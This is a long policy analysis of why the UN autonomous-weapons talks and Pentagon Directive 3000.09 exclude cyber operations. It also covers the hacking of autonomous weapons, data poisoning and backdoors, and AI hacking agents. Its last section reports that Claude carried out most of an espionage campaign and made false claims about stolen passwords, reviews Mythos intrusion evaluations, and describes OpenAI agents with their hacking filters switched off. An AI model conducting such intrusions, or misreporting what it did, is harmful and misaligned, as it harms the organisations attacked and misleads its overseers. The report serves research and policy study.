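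A small edit to the cyber report in 2025 removed a possible link between cyber operations and autonomous weapons. An early draft referred to states using information technology alongside conventional weapons in conflicts, but the next version did not. CADE's *OEWG Chair releases Zero Draft and Rev 1 of the Final Report* suggests that states may have worried that the wording assigned blame or legitimised military cyber operations. This explanation is plausible but speculative.

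The working group's chair urged states to keep to a single track from then on, and they did. Under resolution 80/16, the General Assembly replaced the temporary groups with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. According to namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), delegates discussed threats, rules of responsible behaviour, international law, confidence-building and help for states with less capacity, and Russia again emphasised the need for legally binding agreements. Autonomous cyber capabilities have no separate heading, but a state could raise them under threats or international law.

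### What delegates said about cyber in 2026

On the morning of 31 August 2026, about thirty delegations and organisations discussed the paragraph that describes an autonomous weapon. The United Nations transcript records no proposal from any of them to include or exclude software that attacks computers. Türkiye mentioned cyber attacks only as one of the conditions in which a weapon might need some autonomy to complete its mission. Norway argued for a broad description but assumed that most weapons are designed to cause "some kind of kinetic effect".

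INHR, a non-governmental organisation that runs dialogues between experts from the leading military AI states, came closest to raising cyber. Its speaker warned about agentic AI, meaning systems that can perceive, remember, decide and act without step-by-step direction. The speaker said such a system may stay nominally under human control while pursuing its objective in ways the commander never intended. This description fits a hacking agent well, but INHR was talking about military AI in general and did not mention cyber operations.

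Brazil's proposal that afternoon to require "physical" force would have excluded many cyber operations, but it did not mention them, and the chair responded only to the wording. On 3 September he opened the agenda item "other matters", which he had described as the place for issues the rest of the agenda had missed, but nobody asked to speak.

This silence is good evidence of what mattered to governments when they settled the description, but much weaker evidence about the whole three years. The group also met for ten days in each of 2024 and 2025, and the chair did much of the bargaining in informal consultations. A delegate could have raised cyber weapons there and then dropped the subject.

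The preparatory material also focused on physical domains. UNIDIR wrote a field manual on how IHL applies to autonomous weapons, with scenarios showing how armed forces might use them. It presented the manual in March 2026 and ran four workshops on the scenarios during the last session. The meeting page of the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), describes the scenarios as covering "air, land, and sea". Many armed forces also treat cyberspace as a domain of warfare, and UNIDIR had published Vignard's paper on the connection between cyber operations and autonomous weapons nine years earlier. UNIDIR may simply have followed what states were discussing, but the scenarios would not have prompted a delegate who learned the subject from them to think about software.

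### Why the tracks stayed apart

The 2013 decision and the group's 2016 and 2023 mandates all refer to "emerging technologies" in the area of lethal autonomous weapons without limiting these to physical ones, so a formal exclusion does not explain why cyber was left out. Timing is probably part of the reason. Cyber operations already had a UN forum when the weapons talks began, so a government that wanted to discuss them could do so there. This probably discouraged some governments from raising cyber in Geneva, although that is an inference from the dates.

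The word "conventional" in the CCW's name may also have shaped what delegates expected to discuss, though it probably gave them no good legal reason to leave software out. Vignard observed in 2017 that the talks concentrated on conventional weapon systems and that other technologies had not featured widely. But diplomats generally use "conventional" for any weapon that is not nuclear, chemical or biological, and the CCW already bans blinding laser weapons, which injure people with light alone.

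The word "lethal" has had a more visible effect. On 31 August Russia argued that lethality is integral to the group's mandate. It said that unless the description referred to causing death, the text would also cover cases in which a system damaged only infrastructure, which would go beyond the mandate. This argument would exclude nearly every known cyber operation, although Russia was not speaking about software. Norway replied that "lethal" describes at most what a weapon can do, and that nobody should have to wait for a weapon's effects to find out whether it is covered.

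The best-documented explanation is that different people handle the two subjects. Vignard reported in 2017 that they usually came from different sections of their foreign ministries, and that each expert group tended to treat its technology as if it were developing in isolation. UNIDIR had tried to bring the two groups together in November 2015 with a meeting on cyber operations, AI and autonomy. Ministries may have reorganised since Vignard wrote. It is also unclear whether the separate teams led to the separate talks or resulted from them, because a ministry that has to staff two forums will naturally appoint two teams. Once the teams exist, however, an arms control diplomat who wants to raise cyber in Geneva has to persuade colleagues who are busy with a different negotiation.

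Much of the momentum behind the weapons talks came from campaigners, whose case has always been about machines that kill people. The name "killer robots" and the involvement of an expert on unlawful killings both date from the beginning. In 2026 Stop Killer Robots still told delegates that the text's main gap was its failure to address weapons that target people. Vignard found that many civil society groups worked on privacy and surveillance in cyberspace, but found no significant engagement with international security. So nobody outside government was pressing states to connect cyber operations with autonomous weapons. The campaign's framing is documented, but its effect on the agenda is inferred. It is hard to blame the campaign much for the omission of cyber, since governments write the mandates and a demand to regulate code as well would have been harder to explain to the public.

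Some observers suspect that cyber was left out of the Geneva talks simply because states want to keep their cyber options open, but that wish better explains the lack of binding cyber rules. States certainly have the motive. ICT4Peace's *The Weaponisation of Cyberspace and a New “Global Mechanism” at the UN* counts about forty states with cyber units in their armed forces, most of them thought capable of offensive operations. In 2025 states also dropped proposals for oversight of commercial intrusion tools from the cyber report. But this doesn't prove that the motive kept cyber out of Geneva, because the same governments want to keep their options open on drones, which have been on the Geneva agenda since 2014. Russia, moreover, keeps asking for a binding agreement on information security.

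Consensus probably matters more, because it rewards delegations that keep the scope narrow. There is good evidence of this for the text as a whole. Norway called the June 2026 description "a marked step back" from the previous version but accepted it for the sake of agreement, warning that a limit is hard to raise once set. The chair described the group's task as "Nothing less, but also nothing more", reminded delegates that they had the room for only 30 more hours, and asked them to avoid political statements outside the mandate. India was already worried that the text might hamper civilian technology, because the components of these weapons are "essentially dual use", and adding software would have greatly increased that worry.

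A government that wanted rules on cyber weapons therefore had a reason to say nothing, since raising the subject might have prevented agreement on drones. This is an inference, because delegates do not usually announce proposals they decided not to make. The incentive will be the same in 2027 and 2028, when any party can again block an instrument it considers too broad. Opponents of including cyber will also have a stronger argument than they did before 2026. India told the preparatory meeting that states must avoid "parallel mandates", and South Korea warned against fragmented efforts. Both were defending the Geneva talks against a rival process on autonomous weapons, but now that the cyber mechanism is permanent, a delegation could use the same reasoning to argue that any proposal about software belongs in New York.

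## Why the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive excludes cyber

The US military's policy on autonomous weapons excludes software that attacks computers, although no mandate for the Geneva talks formally does so. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, eighteen months before the first informal meeting in Geneva. The directive excluded cyber systems, and the Pentagon kept that exclusion when it rewrote it in January 2023. People involved have since given two reasons for the exclusion.

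### What the directive requires of other weapons

The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system in the usual way, as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further "intervention by an operator". The 2012 definition had "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the new version defines an operator as a person, so dropping "human" changes little. Supervised weapons also count if they can attack without further input, as a Phalanx gun can in its automatic mode.

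Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if its users intend it to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular enemy flotilla is such a group, but a model of tank is not. The chair of the Geneva talks explained his exception for specific targets in much the same terms in September 2026. Stuxnet would be as hard to classify under the American rule as under his.

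The directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban them. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive does not contain that phrase, and its definition describes weapons that attack with nobody in the loop. The United States told the UN in 2016 that it had deliberately left the "appropriate levels" standard vague because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances (Just Security, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, 2026).

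The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask the operator for more input. Operators must be able to see what the system is doing and have clear procedures for switching its functions off. NotPetya would have failed these requirements, because its code set no limit on where it spread and its makers could not call it back.

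Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree before formal development begins. The same officials must agree again before the armed forces put the weapon into use, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. A substantial later change to the algorithms or intended targets can require a new review.

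Supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles are exempt from the directive's review, which covers the Phalanx in its usual role. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. It is unclear how many weapons have gone through it. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that the Pentagon had earlier said no weapon had needed the review, but that its more recent statements were more ambiguous. The exclusion may therefore have spared cyber tools less scrutiny in practice than the directive's text suggests.

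### Two explanations for the exclusion

The 2023 directive does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". Vignard quotes the original, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), as excluding "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyber systems for cyberspace operations".

The exclusion fits awkwardly with the clause just before it, which applies the directive to "lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic, force". Non-kinetic force works without a projectile or a blast, for example by burning out electronics with microwaves. The directive would cover an autonomous drone that disabled a radar this way, but not a program that disabled the same radar through its network. The two clauses are consistent, since a specific exclusion overrides a general clause. But since the directive covers other non-kinetic force, the Pentagon cannot have left cyber out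 merely because cyber operations are non-kinetic.

The exclusion also leaves open whether code can be a weapon. The same list separately excludes "systems that are not weapon systems", which would have covered cyber capabilities if the drafters had thought none of them could be weapons. The list includes mines too, which the ICRC considers rudimentary autonomous weapons. Citing the directive in Geneva as proof that software cannot be an autonomous weapon would therefore read too much into it.

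Vignard's account of the drafting supports this reading. People familiar with it told her that the Pentagon left cyber out for practical reasons, not because of a principle about how to classify such systems. Addressing cyber's special problems would have delayed a directive that the Pentagon urgently needed for its new robotic systems. Her sources are anonymous and she published their account five years later, but it fits the mixed list of exclusions.

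The Pentagon gave a different reason in 2023. Michael Horowitz, who then directed its emerging capabilities policy office, told reporters that "a number of different policies" already governed cyber systems, and that the department saw no need to add a cyber requirement "at this time". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* quotes his answer, which did not name the policies. Both explanations may be true. Urgency is a good reason for the omission in 2012, but by 2023 the department had had a decade to consider the matter. Horowitz's reason is good only if the other policies do a similar job to the directive.

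Autonomous cyber capabilities were already a practical concern in the directive's first years. Vignard cites Edward Snowden's allegation that MonsterMind, a National Security Agency (NSA) program, was becoming autonomous and might strike back at the source of malware without a person deciding. Snowden warned that an error could start a war.

If the exclusion were deleted, some autonomous cyber weapons might still not need senior review. The review is not required for autonomous weapons that apply "non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets" in accordance with a separate directive on non-lethal weapons. A worm that disables military computers without breaking them might qualify, if that separate directive covers it. Stuxnet would be less likely to qualify because it destroyed machinery. Both programs would still have to meet the requirement of human judgment, because the exemption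 applies only to the review.

### How the Pentagon tests its cyber tools

The most detailed public document on the military's cyber tools is the Department of War's *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), an instruction numbered DoWI 3600.03 and in force since 15 July 2026. The Defense Department has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025. The instruction replaced a January 2022 version that was in force when Horowitz spoke, so the earlier version may have been one of the policies he meant.

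The opening paragraph includes "cyber weapons" among the things to be tested, but the glossary instead defines a wider category, "cyberspace effects and enabling capabilities", meaning tools developed for use under Title 10, the part of US law that governs the armed forces. Some of these tools degrade, disrupt or destroy things in cyberspace, or manipulate systems to cause such effects in the physical world. Others gather information or prepare for a later attack. The Geneva text applies only to systems that engage a target, whereas this category covers both intrusion and effects, so an agent that steals files to prepare an attack needs testing even if it hasn't attacked anything.

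The instruction comes closest to addressing autonomy in its list of what it covers, which includes "any compiled or scripted code employing decision logic to cause an attack effect" and adds that this logic may use AI. Stuxnet's checks for a particular arrangement of motor drives are an example of such logic. Code that makes its own decisions must be tested like the other tools, but it needs no extra approval and faces no special limits.

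Several exclusions narrow the category. Intelligence activities under other legal authorities generally fall outside it, and the NSA keeps its own power to test tools for signals intelligence. The instruction also excludes unmodified public software. An openly available language model might qualify, but the code that connects it to a command line and directs it at an enemy network probably would not. The instruction also excludes techniques that rely on a target's own functions. In the earlier example of an agent that cuts the power to a radar, this would exclude the use of the utility's switching command, but probably not the agent that decides when to send it.

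A table lists about 25 matters for testers to consider and shows which usually apply to attack tools, the platforms that launch them and tools for gaining access. Reliability, safety and cybersecurity apply to all three. Attack tools also need a collateral damage assessment, which estimates the harm to systems, people and organisations other than the target. The glossary counts disruption of civilian data, as well as infrastructure, as collateral damage, so this assessment would cover many effects that do not, in Israel's view, make an operation an "attack" in law. Testers also consider "co-optability", or how easily someone else could take over a tool and reuse it.

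"Command and control" is on the list for all three types of tool. Under that heading, testers could check whether a commander can stop a program after launching it, but the instruction does not tell them to. The detailed standards are in a separate guidebook, which may cover this but is on a website open only to authorised users.

Before testing begins, the responsible organisation also has to assess how a tool might interact with critical infrastructure, including power systems and the systems that control nuclear weapons. The assessment sets limits to keep the test safe, but nothing requires the same limits to apply in an operation.

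The waiver rules give a lot of discretion to combatant commanders, the generals and admirals who run US operations in a region or in a field such as cyberspace. In an emergency, a commander may waive one or more of the listed considerations, but never all of them, for a tool used under the commander's own authority. If the operation falls under US Cyber Command's authority, the commander must ask its head instead. In the template for these requests, the waiver's length "can be unlimited", but the head of Cyber Command decides how long to grant. Someone must still complete the skipped tests later and report on the consequences. Even so, an officer who urgently wants a tool can sometimes waive its tests, whereas under Directive 3000.09 only the deputy secretary can waive the senior review.

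The instruction does not require human judgment or mention autonomy. It is meant to give commanders confidence that a tool "performs as designed", and a program designed to find and attack targets by itself could pass. Stuxnet might well have passed. A language-model agent is harder to test this way because it may take different steps on every run, so a good result in the test range is weaker evidence of what it will do on an enemy's network. Evaluators must also document the conditions in which a tool would fail. This could limit how commanders use an agent, but only if the evaluators can anticipate those conditions.

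Suppose the cyber unit in the radar example submitted its agent for testing. A careful collateral damage assessment would probably identify the 3,000 homes and the clinic on the same line. It might also show that the agent could shut down the whole substation if the first breaker did not respond. The commander would then know the risk, but the instruction would not require anyone to approve the agent's choice of breaker or to limit what it could switch off. If the unit instead developed an autonomous drone to bomb the radar, the design would have to allow for human judgment, and senior officials would normally review it twice. Classified rules on who may approve a cyber operation may fill part of this gap. But the public versions of what Horowitz calls "different policies" cover whether cyber tools work and what damage they may do, not how much a person must decide.

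### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, after a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over the military use of its models, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the secretary of war 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required yearly reviews after that. The memorandum does not mention the cyber exclusion. No updated directive was publicly available in early December, so it is not known whether the exclusion survives. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued an update without publishing it.

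The memorandum does cover AI cyber tools. It requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be "controllable", meaning that people can watch what a system does and its results, and can "take corrective action" when necessary. A hacking agent that its operators could not watch or stop would not meet this standard. But operators could meet it by correcting an agent's mistakes afterwards, without judging beforehand whether an attack was acceptable. The standard also applies only to AI, so it would probably not cover a crude worm with fixed rules, even though a worm can be much harder to stop.

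Other recent plans suggest that the Pentagon still associates autonomy with physical machines. It is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo of 30 November describes the command's mission as building and sustaining "unmanned capabilities". This is weak evidence about the directive, since one command's mission does not determine the scope of a department-wide policy.

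The Pentagon is also under pressure to give software more attention in the update. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security asks where the directive places "agentic warfare", the company Scale AI's term for AI that plans and carries out actions over many steps. Neither is mainly about hacking. But if the Pentagon accepted the CSIS argument and kept the cyber exclusion, software that selected a radar for a missile strike would have to allow for human judgment, while an agent that shut down the same radar through its network would not.

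## Hacking of autonomous weapons as a concern in the talks

The Geneva talks dealt with cyber operations in one form, as a threat to autonomous weapons. In 2019 the CCW's parties agreed that states developing such weapons should consider protecting them from hackers. The wording does not address the conduct of the hackers themselves.

### From the 2016 call to the 2019 principle

In 2016 the parties called for more attention to cyber risks. The group's chair followed up in a discussion paper for the 2017 session, asking whether autonomous machines could "be made foolproof against hacking". Vignard thought industry's answer was clearly no, citing a data scientist at the security company Endgame who had said that even machine-learning security products were not foolproof. In her view, armed forces can and must make weapons harder to hack, but will probably never make one invulnerable.

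The same paper raised the question of whether to think of autonomous systems as physical robots or as virtual machines, which could have led delegates to discuss software that attacks computers. The principles that states agreed on two years later cover hacking but do not settle whether software counts as an autonomous weapon.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reprinted these eleven guiding principles in its yearbook. The group drafted most of them in 2018, and the CCW's parties adopted the list in 2019. The campaign group Article 36 (2019) notes that the later version added only paragraph (c), so the wording on hacking dates from 2018.

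Under principle (f), which covers developing or acquiring new autonomous weapons, states should consider physical security and non-physical safeguards, including "cybersecurity against hacking or data spoofing". Spoofing means feeding a system false data that it accepts as real. States should also consider the risks of proliferation and of terrorists acquiring the weapon. All of these concerns are about the wrong people acquiring or controlling a weapon.

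"Should be considered" is a weak standard because a ministry could meet it by discussing hacking once and changing nothing. Under principle (g), risk assessment and mitigation should also be part of a weapon's design, development, testing and deployment. Neither principle specifies how secure a weapon has to be or who should check.

### Ways to compromise an autonomous weapon

An attacker who finds a flaw in a weapon's software may be able to change what the weapon does, for example by moving its patrol area or adding an entry to its list of hostile radars. The attacker may get in through a maintenance computer, a software update or a component bought from a supplier, as well as through a radio link. Vignard worries about suppliers because armed forces take much of this technology from civilian companies and add military-level security afterwards. A supplier may leave a flaw by accident,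 or someone may plant a backdoor.

False sensor data can mislead a weapon without anyone breaking into it. An enemy could fool a Harpy, for example, by transmitting a fake air-defence radar signal from beside a hospital. Image recognition has a similar weakness. Vignard gives the example of a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car's neural network takes it for a speed-limit sign. The alteration can be too slight for a person to notice, so an operator checking the same picture may not realise anything is wrong.

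An attacker can compromise an autonomous weapon before it is finished by corrupting its training data. A neural network learns to recognise a tank from thousands of examples, and someone who tampers with those examples can train it to make a particular mistake. The finished weapon then works as it was trained to, and it may pass every test that does not include the case the attacker chose. Engineers also find it hard to work out afterwards why a network reached a given decision.

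Jamming blocks the radio link between a weapon and its operator. The operator loses control and can no longer see what the weapon is doing or call off a strike, though the attacker does not gain control either. The weapon then returns, destroys itself or carries on, depending on how its designers programmed it.

Any of these attacks may work on more than one weapon. If an army buys 5,000 identical drones, all of them have the same software flaws, whereas a human gunner's mistake usually affects one gun. Varying the software would limit the damage, but Vignard points out that it would also make it harder for the weapons to work together. Even one successful attack could lead an armed force to ground every weapon of that type while investigators work out whether the cause was an attack, a malfunction or human error.

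Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's director of operational testing, concluded after a 2014 review that nearly all the American weapon systems tested were significantly vulnerable to cyberattack, and that testers were still finding new weaknesses. Gilmore's annual reports identified problems in software and communication links, according to Vignard. The Pentagon later gave the team that won DARPA's 2016 hacking contest a contract to look for coding flaws in military software.

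Gilmore's review is twelve years old and covered weapons in general, so it is poor evidence of how well an autonomous weapon built in 2026 would resist attack. But it shows that large, well-funded programmes with professional testers had serious flaws. Vignard saw no reason to expect autonomous weapons to be immune. Autonomous weapons also usually rely on software for more of their functions than other weapons do.

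### Less supervision and fewer radio links

The main argument that autonomy makes hacking worse is that it makes hacking harder to detect. Someone flying a drone by remote control will probably notice if it turns the wrong way. If the drone flies alone and out of contact, it may attack before anyone knows that something is wrong. Vignard gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw that went undiscovered in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years. She also quotes an estimate DARPA published in 2016 that software flaws went unrepaired for ten months on average. These figures come from ordinary computing. A weapon's code is harder for attackers to obtain, but fewer independent researchers can examine it.

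Longer missions give an attacker more time. If the owner learns of a flaw while the weapon is deployed, they may be unable to repair the software remotely or recall the weapon. Machine learning can make tampering harder to detect, because a system that solves problems in unexpected ways can look much like one that has been tampered with. In 2016, for example, the Go program AlphaGo played a good move that experts called "non-human". Vignard fears that operators who get used to such surprises will lose one of the signs that a weapon has been compromised.

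The opposing argument is that autonomy can make a weapon less vulnerable to interference. A remotely controlled drone needs its link for the whole flight, and an enemy can jam that link or try to take it over. A weapon that needs no link after launch doesn't have this weakness. Vignard mentions in a footnote that some people see this as a reason to build more autonomous weapons, since they would make an arsenal more resilient.

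This argument is strong for jamming but weaker for hacking. A drone without a radio link still has sensors that an enemy can deceive and software that someone installed before launch. Stuxnet, for example, reached computers that seldom connected to the internet. A jammed drone that depends on its operator will often fail to attack, which its owner notices, while a compromised autonomous weapon may attack the wrong target with nobody watching. A navy might reasonably accept the risk of hacking to avoid jamming far out at sea, but that risk is much harder to justify over a town.

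Keeping a weapon under human control can expose it to hacking. Under the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS, states should ensure that weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" have a way to destroy or disable themselves. An enemy could try to use the same channel that lets a commander switch off a weapon. Encryption reduces this risk but does not remove it. The "and/or" allows a designer to leave out the channel and rely on a timer, but then nobody can intervene before the timer runs out.

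### Escalation that nobody intended

Cyber operations and autonomous weapons could also interact in ways that neither side planned. Vignard compares this to "flash crashes", in which trading programs react to one another and drive prices down before people can step in, and calls the military equivalent a "flash conflict". She gives the example of two booksellers on an online marketplace whose pricing programs, both working as intended, kept reacting to each other until a biology textbook that normally sold for under $40 was priced at more than $23 million.

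Suppose one state's software is exploring a rival's air-defence network and accidentally cuts the link to armed patrol drones. The drones' designers assumed that a lost link means jamming before an attack, so the drones move towards the border. The first state's defences detect them and prepare to fire. Each system has followed its instructions, and the people in charge on both sides may have had only a few minutes to understand what was happening. Someone who wanted a war could also set off this sequence deliberately.

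The evidence for this danger is an analogy with markets. An armed force can slow the sequence by requiring a person to approve the first shot. Still, the danger comes from combining autonomous weapons with cyber capabilities, and Vignard found in 2017 that few experts had considered it.

She also expected a slower kind of escalation, in which autonomous weapons give an enemy a reason to develop cyber operations against them, their owners make the weapons harder to hack, and the enemy then develops better operations. She thought this could be destabilising because states had not yet agreed how international law applied in either field.

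### Cybersecurity in the 2026 text

The December 2025 draft has no provision on cybersecurity, hacking or spoofing, though some of its measures come close to covering these. One requires that a weapon must not be able to change its own mission parameters significantly without human intervention, but this addresses changes made by the weapon, not by an intruder. Another concerns "unintended bias, including bias in data sets", which does not describe the deliberate corruption of training data. The draft also calls for tests that include realistic simulations of the weapon's use. A conscientious tester would simulate an enemy trying to hack the weapon, but the draft does not require this.

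The GGE on LAWS's earlier *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) also had no wording of its own on cybersecurity. It only reaffirmed relevant paragraphs of previous documents, including the 2016 conference's decision on the group.

The final report of September 2026 probably has no provision on hacking. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which reviewed the July draft, lists the provisions the ICRC most wanted to keep and two it wanted to add, none of which is about hacking. The additions would ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

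Delegates discussed the neighbouring safeguards on the afternoon of 2 September. Australia, Ukraine, Peru and the United Kingdom spoke at length about legal reviews, testing or reliability, but the United Nations transcript does not record any of them asking for protection against hacking. The chair did not mention cybersecurity when he went through the main changes to the draft the next morning. Presenting the adopted text a week later, he referred to "a broad range of risk mitigation measures", according to the transcript, again without mentioning cybersecurity. States could still read a general measure like this as covering hacking.

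The chair did not explain the omission in either statement, so the reasons are partly guesswork. States may have left out all of principle (f) without objecting to cybersecurity in particular. According to the United Nations transcript, Armenia regretted on 3 September that the revised draft did not address the transfer of these weapons or their diversion to other users. Those subjects are close to the parts of the principle about terrorists and proliferation. The principle also applies when states develop or acquire weapons, and the final report no longer refers to design and development.

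A cybersecurity provision would probably have met the same resistance as other technical requirements. The July draft required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Some delegations questioned how predictable or reliable a weapon had to be, and they could also have asked how secure it had to be. Traceability would have been especially useful against tampering. The United Kingdom, which preferred to refer only to explainability, explained on 2 September that traceability concerns the ability to reconstruct a system's life cycle, including where its data came from. An investigator would need that information to find corrupted training data. Human Rights Watch says the final report dropped all four terms, and it blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text.

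Delegates may also have seen no need to repeat a principle they had already adopted. The group's mandate required it to build on its earlier conclusions, and the United Kingdom cited principle (e), on legal reviews, during the same debate. But this explains little, because the drafts repeated other principles, such as human accountability for what machines do. Someone may have given a better reason in the chair's informal consultations.

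### The attacker's side

Discussing cyber as a threat to weapons made it a question of weapon safety, alongside testing and training. States could easily agree on this, since every government wants only its own forces to control its weapons. It also let them discuss hacking without saying whether hacking should have limits. A state that protects its drones well has followed principle (f), even if its cyber unit is looking for ways to hack other countries' drones. If Vignard is right about the race between protection and attack, following the principle could even encourage more advanced cyber operations, which the principle does not restrict.

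Protecting weapons from hacking and using cyber capabilities are no longer separate issues when the attacker's software is itself autonomous. For example, a language-model agent could take over an enemy's armed drone during a war, pick a new target and order the drone to strike, with nobody approving either the target or the order. Unlike an agent that opens a circuit breaker, which may involve no weapon, this one would control an armed drone. Together, the agent and the drone would select and engage a target without human intervention, so they plausibly fit the UN description of an autonomous weapon, even though they belong to opposing sides.

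The people who released the agent would still have to obey the law of armed conflict, but they would probably struggle to do so with a weapon they had never tested and a target they had not chosen. Principle (f) would apply only to the drone's owner, who should have considered better cybersecurity when acquiring the drone.

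## What AI hacking agents have done since 2024

Since 2025, AI agents have broken into real companies with little human direction, but an agent taking over an armed drone is still hypothetical. A state-linked group used agents to spy, while AI companies and the British government were only testing models. The cases also differed in how much people decided, which matters more to the autonomous weapons debate than how skilful the agents were.

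### Contests and early tests

The seven machines in DARPA's 2016 contest worked for hours without human help. But the organisers had written the programs for the event, and the machines could do little outside it.

Language models made agents more flexible. In 2024 Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 known flaws in real software. It exploited 87% of them when it was given their public descriptions, but only 7% without them. The sample was small, and the researchers chose every target.

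DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, tested defence. Seven teams built systems to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software, again without human help during the final. According to DARPA, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Attackers also need to be able to find flaws, but the systems in this contest did not break into anything.

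### An espionage campaign run largely by Claude

In mid-September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into "a handful" of them.

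Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets. They also approved moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, using stolen passwords to go further into a network, and the final selection of data to take. Between these approvals, several copies of Claude mapped networks, found flaws, tested passwords and sorted stolen files by intelligence value. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in.

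These percentages measure effort, and someone can do very little of the work and still be in control, as an officer who orders a raid is. The group kept a good deal of control because it chose the targets and gave the main approvals. But some approvals came late. In one database example, Claude created a hidden account for later access and downloaded the results before a person reviewed its work. People also cannot thoroughly check four hours of work in ten minutes, and Claude's reports were unreliable. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that turned out not to work, or presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

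Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic. The security blog mbgsec (2025) complained that the company had published no code, network records or other technical traces that others could use to investigate. It also asked why Chinese spies who wanted secrecy would use an American company's model when they had plenty of Chinese ones. These objections are fair, and Anthropic could only see what happened on its own service. Still, the company admitted that few of the break-ins succeeded and that its model made things up. It would probably have left out these admissions if it had only wanted publicity.

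Anthropic reported theft but no disruption, so the campaign would fall outside the UN description of an autonomous weapon even in wartime. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams, but what those teams did with it is not publicly known.

### Mythos Preview and simulated networks

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model autonomously found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that Anthropic at first limited access to a few large technology firms.

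Some people suspected that Mythos's cyber capabilities were exaggerated. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence and combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. Most of the benchmarks measure exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI says people disagreed partly because there were two versions of the model. The early one was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the one Anthropic gave its partners in April was much better.

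The group was less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model. The next version, Mythos 5, followed in June and was modestly better at developing exploits.

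The benchmarks mostly test single skills. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also runs exercises that look more like a whole operation. It gives an agent an objective inside a simulated network, and the agent must complete the attack without anyone approving its steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one such exercise, The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it.

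AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on these multi-step attacks. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview also completed a second exercise, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, so it is the closest of these tests to Stuxnet.

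AISI's simulated networks are easier to attack than many real ones because they have no active defenders, there is no penalty for setting off alarms, and the agent starts with access to the network. Quinn reported that AISI therefore could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Three months later, agents from another company broke into a real business that had not agreed to take part in any test, which partly answered the question.

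### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. In the test, an agent gets a description of a real flaw and has to build a working attack on a practice copy of the software. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated from the others and from the internet. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

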